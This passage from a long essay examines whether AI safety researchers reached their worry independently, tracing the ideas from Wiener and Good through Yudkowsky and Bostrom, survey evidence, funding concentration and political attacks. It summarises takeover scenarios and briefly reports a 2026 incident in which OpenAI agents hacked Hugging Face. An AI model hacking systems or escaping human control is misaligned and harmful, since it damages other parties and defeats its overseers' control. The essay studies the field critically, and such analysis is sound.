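| Wiener, 1960 | Fast machines pursue the wrong purpose before people can intervene | Butler, folk tales | Probably, for the argument about purposes |
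| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence ends the human era and can't be confined | Good, von Neumann, Drexler, fiction | Partly |
| Yudkowsky, from 1998 | An intelligence explosion is deadly without the right goals | Vinge, Good | Partly |
| Bostrom, 2003 | A superintelligence could have any goal, even making paperclips | Vinge, Yudkowsky | No |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Most goals lead to self-protection and gathering resources | Yudkowsky, Legg and Drexler, for discussion | Partly |
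| Legg, 2008 | Machine intelligence can be measured and may be dangerous | Hutter, for the measure | Cannot be placed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The full case that catastrophe is the default | Good, Yudkowsky, Omohundro | No |
| Russell, from 2013 | Giving machines fixed objectives is the underlying mistake | Wiener, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | Partly |

### Where the lines met

The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both spoke. Omohundro spoke the next year, before he published his paper on AI drives. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010, and the event helped them reach the investor Peter Thiel, who backed both the institute and DeepMind.

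Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's writings in 2009 and arranged to meet him. He then gave money to the institute, invested early in DeepMind, and in 2012 helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Within a few years, a single reader of Yudkowsky had connected a nonprofit, a company and a university. Someone who encountered the worry at each of them could easily have thought that the three institutions had reached it independently.

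In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, brought several dozen people together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg, Russell and Tallinn attended, as did Katja Grace and Thomas Dietterich, who later disagreed about the AI Impacts survey. An open letter released after the meeting called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and its wording was mild enough that Yann LeCun signed it. Elon Musk, who also attended, gave $10 million for such research.

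Researchers who began to worry after the San Juan meeting are much harder to treat as independent, because by then the argument had well-known professors, grants and press coverage behind it. But the meeting also exposed the argument to machine learning experts who had no loyalty to the people who first made it and could have found its mistakes. Some of them remained unconvinced, which shows that they judged it for themselves.

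### Several discoveries or a few writers?

lukeprog favours the view that the ideas grew gradually as they passed from mind to mind, and his timeline runs from Butler to Vinge by way of novels, lectures and forgotten papers. He hoped that the history would reduce hero worship and help to show how often people reach these conclusions independently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise name Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky, Vinge and others as earlier contributors to the discussion.

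The timeline is good evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not invent the worry, but much weaker evidence of how often people discovered it independently. lukeprog searched old texts for ideas he already knew from new ones, and labelled what he found with Bostrom's terms. This search could find writers who had reached the worry, but not the many who thought about intelligent machines and never became worried. The timeline also includes ideas repeated from earlier writers. For example, Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may make the human race redundant, and both phrases come almost word for word from Good.

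Even the early writers who didn't read one another had a good deal in common. Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge were all mathematicians. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, and Good and Vinge both credited science fiction. *Machine Smart*, a review of *Superintelligence* in Issues in Science and Technology, places the book at the end of a line of stories that runs from the golem to Asimov and Vinge. Such stories are a possible source of shared error, since storytellers choose plots for excitement rather than probability.

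Critics who trace the field's ancestry can also miss part of it. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, derives the concern with existential risk from cybernetics and transhumanism. He quotes Wiener's sentence about the growing dominance of machines but leaves out the words in which Wiener traces the worry to the Victorian novelist Butler, so it looks like a product of cybernetics.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes the opposite view to lukeprog's. It traces modern AI alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values, to Yudkowsky's work, and says established academics such as Bostrom and Russell later brought it to mainstream researchers. The article doesn't measure how many people Yudkowsky influenced, but the citations largely support its account for the years after 1998. Every other author in the table from that period credits him except Legg, who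 moved in the same circle. Good had called for an association to study the problem in 1970 and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980, but no lasting field formed until the Singularity Institute and its readers built one.

Both accounts are right about different claims. Several people noticed that machines might escape human control, and Wiener and Good probably did so separately. That gives perhaps two or three independent opinions that the danger is possible. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, who knew each other, developed the claim that catastrophe is likely unless researchers first solve a technical problem about goals, and Russell wrote an important restatement of it. Turing, Wiener and Good never saw that argument, so they cannot count as having agreed with it.

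## How many worried researchers trace their views to the same writers and organisations?

Several groups have surveyed people in AI safety about what influenced them or whose judgment they rely on. The results show the main shared sources fairly well, but we can't use them to estimate how many worried researchers drew on those sources. Most of the samples are several years old. The respondents volunteered or were invited, and nearly all had already joined the field or a community around it. The samples would include few people who became worried after reading a machine learning paper and never visited a forum or went to a meet-up.

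### The Open Philanthropy survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or wanted to do, work it considered important for the long-term future. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies. Many worked on AI or planned to, but others worked on biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the AI Impacts survey.

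Respondents first named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, scored a strong effect as 10 points, a moderate one as 3 and a slight one as 1, counting hindrances as negative.

Seven influences scored well on every measure Rose used: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences; local and university groups; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, scored well on only some measures. Much of OpenAI's score came from its own employees, who tended to say that working there had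 helped them.

The highest-scoring influences in the survey got about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Rose had thought beforehand that a few might matter over a hundred times as much as the rest. Open Philanthropy reports that no influence got more than 10% of the total, so the chance that two points drawn at random went to the same influence is at most 10%. Answers to the open question were just as scattered. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put FHI among their top four, yet it ranked fifth among the organisations, writings and people that Rose tracked.

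Some of this variety arises because the list separates closely connected influences. It counts FHI separately from the writings of Bostrom, who founded and directed it, and LessWrong separately from the writings of Yudkowsky, who started it. Rose also had to split the credit between MIRI and CFAR for the programmes they ran jointly. If half of all the points went to one family of connected influences, two points drawn at random would both come from that family 25% of the time, even if no single member had more than 10%. The number of influences people mention is therefore a poor guide to the number of lineages.

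People can also belong to a lineage without having read its books. When Rose included conversations and other direct contact, organisations got about 40% of the credit, particular people 30%, books and other writings 15%, and groups and forums 10%. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got between 40% and 55% of the credit given to groups. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, so many of them probably met the ideas as students in one of a few places.

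A more basic problem with using the survey here is that Rose asked people what had helped them do good, not what had convinced them that AI is dangerous. Singer is best known for his work on poverty and animals, so his high score probably reflects how respondents became altruists more than their views on AI. A job that made someone more effective could score as highly as a book that changed their mind. About half of the 867 answers to the open question had no clear connection with effective altruism, and some people credited their family or their own temperament.

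The answers also changed with the form of the question. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose checked the answers of 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth chose a top influence from the list that they had left out of their four most important factors, and passed over one they had included. Open Philanthropy notes, in discussing another survey question, that people may remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. For example, someone who has worked at FHI for five years may sincerely exaggerate how much Bostrom's book once influenced them, or may have forgotten an earlier doubt that the book never answered.

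Better analysis of the data can't fix any of this, because of how Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite. Its advisers recommended people they knew and considered promising, and who were familiar enough with effective altruism to find the questions natural. Some of the advisers worked for organisations on the list. People in such a sample were almost certain to credit effective altruism with a large influence, whatever the pattern among worried researchers in general.

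### Eleven careers

Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed eleven people about how they entered the field. All of them were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one of the two. Three named *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours.

The count of three understates the influence of the book and the writers and organisations connected with it. In eight of the eleven accounts, the person read something by Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or spent time at MIRI or FHI. Ramana Kumar read Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong around 2008, when the forum was new. He later attended a MIRI workshop, made many connections there, and joined the safety team at DeepMind. Someone who classified researchers by employer would list him under a commercial laboratory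 and miss his ties to LessWrong and MIRI.

But the eight did not all get their worry from these sources. Alex Turner probably did, since *Superintelligence* convinced him during his doctorate that AI safety was a big problem, and he changed both his topic and his supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar's case is less clear. When he was a student, an article on the blog Wait But Why persuaded him that AI would be enormously important. He became worried only later, while working for IBM, when he went to the big AI conferences and felt that people weren't paying attention to the long-term effects. The article may have influenced how he saw the conferences, but FHI can't have caused his worry, because he went there afterwards.

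Two of the others, Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, mention neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky but had contact with the same network. Perez took up machine learning after 80,000 Hours suggested it could be an impactful career, and Hendrycks took up AI on the advice of someone who later worked at Open Philanthropy.

John Wentworth comes closest to having arrived at his views independently. He spent five years as a data scientist after college and became interested in agency, roughly what it takes for something to have goals and act on them. At first he wasn't thinking about AI. In 2018 MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, a series on the same subject, and parts of it strikingly resembled his own research. He went to MIRI's summer programme that year and then received a grant to work on AI safety.

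This is good evidence that MIRI's question about agency isn't just a quirk of its founders, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Wentworth already knew of the rationalist community and AI safety in college, so he may have got part of the framing from them, even though neither was his main focus. He also arrived separately only at a research problem, and someone can find agency deep and badly understood without thinking that AI will kill anyone.

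Eleven people are too few to support percentages, and Nonlinear warns that they are not a random sample. One of them, Vael Gates, said they shouldn't be considered an AI safety researcher. The interviews also leave out everyone who read *Superintelligence* and went back to their old topic. Without them, we can't tell how persuasive the book was, or whether it mainly gave a direction to people who would have been receptive to any similar argument.

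### Whose forecasts people rely on

Deference is easier to study for AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some very advanced level) because people often pass on a date without explaining it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggests that everyone may be treating everyone else's dates as independent when nearly all of them come from about ten people. It invited readers to take a survey, in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the person or source they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

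Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

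The survey's two analysts then grouped sources whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. One group contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's "bio anchors" report, which uses the human brain as one reference point to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for very advanced AI. A second group contained MIRI and Yudkowsky, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. The analysts put the remaining answers under self-reliance or "everyone else".

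The grouping matters because a reader who hears similar dates from Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may be hearing one calculation three times. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their three opinions would count as one and a half independent opinions. The 0.5 is illustrative, since the analysts had no measurements of error. They grouped the names by judgment and considered other groupings possible. Some of the people in the "everyone else" group probably defer to Cotra or Yudkowsky, so their opinions aren't all independent either.

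Many respondents said they relied on themselves, which is encouraging if they were right. But these communities admire independent thinking, and the survey didn't define how much work someone must do before a borrowed view counts as their own. One forum user who took the survey later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they had mostly picked up the beliefs of the people around them. A commenter under the original post described how this can happen without dishonesty. A trusted friend gives a date and some technical reasons for it. The listener believes they are weighing the reasons, but they would have accepted almost any plausible reasons from that friend, and they never hear the counterarguments the friend didn't know or mention.

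Another comment describes a case from 2018, when its author kept hearing that AI would soon pass a certain milestone. More than a dozen people said so, and when asked why, they replied that many smart people they trusted were saying it. The author then talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, which isn't very surprising, because Hassabis was in an excellent position to know. A listener would have been right to count the dozen as one opinion, since they shared a source, and to give that opinion a good deal of weight.

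These were volunteers on two forums a month before ChatGPT appeared, and many have surely changed their minds since. More importantly, a timeline isn't an estimate of danger. Someone can borrow Cotra's date but have their own reasons for thinking what happens then will be harmless or terrible.

### How the community produces and spreads its views

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied what people in AI safety do together, which surveys of individuals miss. They examined the field's forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions as an ethnographer might. According to their summary for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and methods of producing knowledge. Career advice and forums bring people in, while forecasts, papers and prizes give them questions to work on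 and ways to earn recognition. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the public hears the same ideas from several kinds of organisation.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on this study to warn of a risk of monoculture, where everybody comes to think alike. It points to close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer makes the related complaint that worried researchers, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

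Ahmed and colleagues describe a plausible way errors could spread, but they didn't measure how often it happens. A forum can spread a mistake to thousands of readers or bring a correction from a stranger within the hour, and the study doesn't show which happens more. The study's perspective deserves the same scrutiny as that of the AI Impacts team. Ahmed had earlier done research for the AI Now Institute, a centre of critical scholarship on AI, and a member of the AI safety community might have chosen different practices as typical.

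Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed who worked with whom on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. Ethics researchers were also insular, with 68.2% of their collaborations staying within ethics. Only 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields.

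People who write papers together probably influence one another, so co-authorship is a reason to expect some shared errors. But Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, so a paper on the robustness of image classifiers can count as safety work whatever its authors think about extinction. They also left out preprints that never reached a conference, which is how a lot of AI safety work appears. The two fields may also be less separate than the headline result suggests, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the data had work that matched keywords from both.

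### How much worried researchers disagree

If worried researchers had all taken their views from the same book, they should at least agree about what the danger is. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett asked 135 researchers at organisations such as MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The 75 who replied divided their probability between five scenarios and a category for anything else.

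In the first scenario, the one most readers remember from *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. In the second, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically together. In the third, AI gradually pursues easily measured targets instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

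The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed sharply. Every scenario was given a probability of 70% or more by at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Confidence was also low, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (certainty).

Sixty-nine percent said they now considered the *Superintelligence* scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply repeat Bostrom. Another possible explanation, though less flattering, is that Bostrom's argument persuaded people to worry and they kept worrying after they stopped believing it.

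That would be a bad sign if they had nothing to put in its place, but sometimes a conclusion is worth keeping after the first argument for it fails. Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move but wrong about the cause, and geologists later found a better explanation. Clarke and colleagues' data don't show which description fits AI safety. Because the probabilities had to add up to 100%, people who became more afraid of war had to lower another probability, even if they found Bostrom's scenario as plausible as ever. And since everyone was told to assume a catastrophe, the answers don't show whether anybody had become less worried overall.

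The alternatives also came from a small circle. Christiano described the second and third scenarios in a single essay, and the survey referred respondents to Karnofsky for misuse and to Allan Dafoe, who worked at FHI, for war. Two of these three men appear in the Open Philanthropy group of the deference survey. But the category for other scenarios had the highest median, 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents wrote in had never been published, so at least some respondents had ideas they couldn't have found in the standard texts.

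Researchers disagree about the size of the risk, too. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied, as he reported in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. He asked how likely an existential catastrophe was as a result of too little technical safety research, and as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One respondent gave 10% and 15%, and another gave 60% to both. These medians are well above those in the AI Impacts surveys, as one would expect from people who chose to work on AI risk. Some of the answers were rough. The respondent who gave 10% and 15% had spent about three minutes on the question, after many days on related ones.

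Such a wide range shows that the 44 weren't all repeating the same number, but as with the AI Impacts answers, it doesn't rule out a shared error.

AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked them for their own opinions and for their guesses about the others' opinions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a person's mind can) within five years, but they believed that other researchers did. They also underestimated how optimistic their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment in time.

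So a newcomer who deferred to the field's supposed consensus could have ended up more alarmed than the field was. People can share an error this way without following a leader, since everyone may be adjusting to a majority that doesn't exist. AE Studio found something similar among roughly 250 people active in effective altruism. They expected the community to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but on average they preferred global health and animal welfare. Involvement in effective altruism is therefore a crude sign of what someone thinks about AI.

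One reader objected that the alignment sample would consist mainly of junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year, at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. That is a reasonable defence of the sample as representative of working alignment researchers, but it doesn't help establish where their views came from, because a survey that recruits on LessWrong will mostly reach its readers.

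Members of the field have also looked for its faults. One part of McLean's Big Picture AI Safety interviews, reported in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024), focused on that question. People willing to criticise their own movement are less likely to be mere followers, but they can criticise its tactics or culture at length without re-examining the belief that brought everyone into it.

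### The people nobody asked

The surveys of influence and deference cover a few hundred people, some of whom probably took part in more than one. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about half of the respondents gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. They come from the general population of authors at leading AI conferences, and there is no reason to assume they reached their view the same way as someone who works at MIRI. Some may have read Bostrom, others may have read a newspaper, and others may have built a system that behaved unexpectedly.

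A study of how many worried researchers share a source should start with researchers chosen for what they believe, not for the community they belong to. The most useful questions would be what they had read or heard before they became worried, and whether they had since changed their minds about any of it. Researchers who read the same things and remained unworried should get the same questions. If both groups were equally likely to have read *Superintelligence*, having read it would tell us little about why anyone is worried.

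## Do shared funders make worried researchers less independent?

Most AI safety work outside companies and governments depends on one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A grant can't pass on a mistaken argument the way a book can, but a funder can reward a conclusion, hire people who have already reached it, or pay for it to be heard. Each of these makes agreement among researchers weaker evidence for the conclusion, in a different way.

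### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts all the foundation's grants for the field up to 2023 at $330 million.

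The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum digest for people seeking grants, compares Coefficient with other funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because the funds give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
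| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| All others listed | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than the bulletin's, but it still gives a share of about 70%. Two dollars drawn at random from the 2025 column would have a 54% chance of coming from the same funder. Funding is therefore far more concentrated than the influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, where no single influence received more than 10% of the credit.

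The smaller funders aren't fully separate either. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors and directs their money. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who read Yudkowsky in 2009, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Moskovitz are backing a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was another large source in 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November.

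Coefficient Giving is trying to depend less on its founders. It reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. But much of the future funding will come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values those pledges at $37.8 billion, at the company's February 2026 valuation. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. If those prices fell, some of the organisations that check the companies could lose much of their income.

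### Can a grant change someone's mind?

Suppose a researcher judges correctly whether AI is dangerous 70% of the time, but a grant gives her a 50% chance of calling it dangerous whatever the evidence. She will then call it dangerous 85% of the time if it is and 65% of the time if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio of her opinion falls from 2.3 to 1.3. If ten such researchers called AI dangerous, and the money swayed each of them independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that it is by about 15. Ten researchers without grants would multiply the odds by nearly 4,800. If money works like this, a reader should heavily discount the opinion of everyone who takes it.

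A large grant doesn't always change a researcher's mind, as one case at Stanford shows. In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News carried a Washington Post report on Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. They taught a class on human extinction together, and Open Philanthropy gave them more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. Luby seems to have found the arguments about AI persuasive. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, and he said "Not happening" to the idea that AI could take over all the computers it needed to end humanity. He had become more willing to make room for AI safety, but the reason was ChatGPT and the models that followed it. This single case can't show how often grants do change minds.

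Money also can't explain why some people were worried before the field had any funding. Campos and Schiff date MIRI's turn to the dangers of AI to 2005, and Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk to 2016. The philosopher Peter Singer points out in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Turing gave his warning in the 1950s. These dates are evidence that the field's founders weren't worried because of money, but they are little help in judging someone who joined in 2025, when there were salaries for people worried about AI.

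Several grantees and allies have disagreed with Open Philanthropy. It funded MIRI, although the people who shaped the foundation's strategy thought AI safety was more tractable than MIRI did. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI also drew criticism from within the field, as Campos and Schiff describe. Critics said the money had sped up dangerous technology, while defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere and that the grant gave the foundation some say over safety. These disputes are weaker evidence of independence than Edwards's case, because people on both sides thought AI was dangerous, whereas Edwards took the money and rejected that premise.

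Influence on the funder's own staff is just as hard to identify. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, joined to work on global health and was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI. He now thinks the early bets on AI safety look prescient. He may have changed his mind because AI progressed as his colleagues had predicted, because he spent a decade among those colleagues, or both.

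### Choosing people who already agree

A funder can get a unanimous staff without changing anyone's mind, by hiring people who already agree. If 1,000 people who are each right 70% of the time consider a false claim, about 300 will accept it, and a funder who believes it can hire 100 of them. If the claim were true, about 700 would accept it and the funder could hire an equally unanimous staff, so the staff's unanimity is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Each of them still reasoned independently, so this is a reason to discount the number who agree, but not any one person's argument. The remedy is to survey people the funder didn't choose, as AI Impacts tried to do with conference authors.

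There is much better evidence that funders select researchers who already share their views than that funding changes researchers' minds, partly because funders are open about what they select for. The bulletin lists Tallinn's priorities, which include speed limits for AI, off-switches and veto committees. There is nothing sinister in this, since a cancer charity also prefers applicants who think cancer is worth studying. But the charity's grantees would be a poor sample for estimating how many doctors consider cancer the most important disease.

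Selection can begin before anyone applies for a grant. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was offering student leaders up to $80,000 a year, and AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's group, planned to recruit students broadly and "funnel" the most promising into the field. He wrote that, to protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", who were among the people most likely to notice a mistake. Mukobi had at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but changed his mind after joining an effective altruism club and watching the technology improve. The training programmes these funders support raise the same problem.

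A few people's judgment also decides who gets funded. Coefficient Giving has sped up its process so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute. Such speed makes sense to people who expect transformative AI within a few years, but it gives colleagues who doubt that premise fewer chances to object.

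### Deciding who gets heard

Funding can also affect which opinions reach the public without changing anyone's mind. As with the newspapers that all printed one agency's report, the right correction is to count the people who assessed the question, however often others repeat their work. It also matters who might have disagreed if someone had paid them to study the question.

The funders have certainly had this effect. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that safety organisations of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress is cited on all sides of the debate, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026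 in *Support us*. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $345,000 grant for an AI Impacts expert survey, according to a grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

The other investigator was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Transformer uses METR to illustrate how closely the field is connected. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that center after leaving OpenAI, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Ajeya Cotra, whose timelines many forum users relied on when she worked at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

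According to Transformer, funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings can mistake groupthink for truth, though its sources thought people generally handled the conflicts of interest in good faith. One example concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. If he is right, funding influenced what researchers studied, which is easier to change than their beliefs.

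Transformer also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, yet it published criticism of the field that Coefficient funds. This counts against the view that the money buys flattering coverage. But the article criticises the field's habits while accepting that AI might be catastrophic, so it doesn't show whether Coefficient would have given the same support to a magazine that rejected the worry altogether.

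In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had come to dominate the study of existential risk, and that dependence on a few sympathetic funders made it harder to challenge. The approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. They also wrote that some scholars had urged them not to publish, for fear of offending those funders. If people censor themselves for this reason, a survey of published work will overstate agreement even when no funder has punished anyone. Their argument does less to undermine the worry about AI itself, because someone can fear extinction from AI without holding any of the three views. We also can't tell from it how many critics stayed silent, because they leave no record.

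### The charge that worry is bought

Politicians and commentators make the much stronger claim that people warn about AI because someone pays them to. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it. He has also called organisations tied to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

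The attacks multiplied in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called AI risk a hoax (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). In a memo circulating in the White House, a Trump political adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Amodei helped build the network behind it (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

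Dario Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she doesn't identify with the term, but both have ties to it. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Transformer notes that Dario signed the movement's pledge to give away at least 10% of his income. These ties don't show that anyone bought Dario's opinion. He had led OpenAI's safety team before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

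The most detailed version of the charge came from Bass (2026), a Substack writer whose post on X drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares had grown to more than $7.7 billion, that the shares fund METR and alarming journalism, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify his claims. The $7.7 billion appears to be an upper limit, because Forbes had estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of a company valued at $965 billion.

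Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Tuna had already told Forbes India, in *Change agents*, that the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Its published donor list, which is incomplete, includes Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not Coefficient.

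These answers address personal profit better than institutional dependence. A foundation with billions in Anthropic shares can give away more if Anthropic does well, and an evaluator that hopes for some of that money has a reason to be gentle with the company. That would be a reason to distrust a favourable report on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't explain well why METR's staff think AI could escape human control, since alarm doesn't obviously raise the value of an AI company. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration worries that slowing AI development could sink the stock market.

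Other critics treat connections as proof. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* links the organisers of an open letter calling for slower AI development to effective altruism through old jobs, donations and forum accounts. This is some evidence that the organisers share a lineage, but it doesn't explain why 1,300 employees of AI companies signed, since the companies they wanted to slow down paid their salaries. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* criticises the Tarbell Center, which Coefficient helps fund, for paying journalists who cover AI. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, so the same money paid for Transformer's criticism of the field's insularity.

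The charge doesn't come only from the right. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attributes much of the movement's rise to the patronage of Silicon Valley's rich. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a narrower and more persuasive complaint. Twelve research organisations formed a forum whose open letter asks AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and he found the same names recurring on their boards and in their histories. Even if everyone involved is sincere, a reader should hesitate to treat two of these evaluators' approvals of the same model as separate checks.

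Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Almost none of them would have received a grant, though some will have read articles that grants paid for.

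## Do shared courses and fellowships pass on the same views?

A few people compiled the reading lists for courses that now teach thousands of people about AI safety. Graduates who agree about the risk may have been persuaded by the readings, or they may have been worried before they applied.

### One newcomer's path

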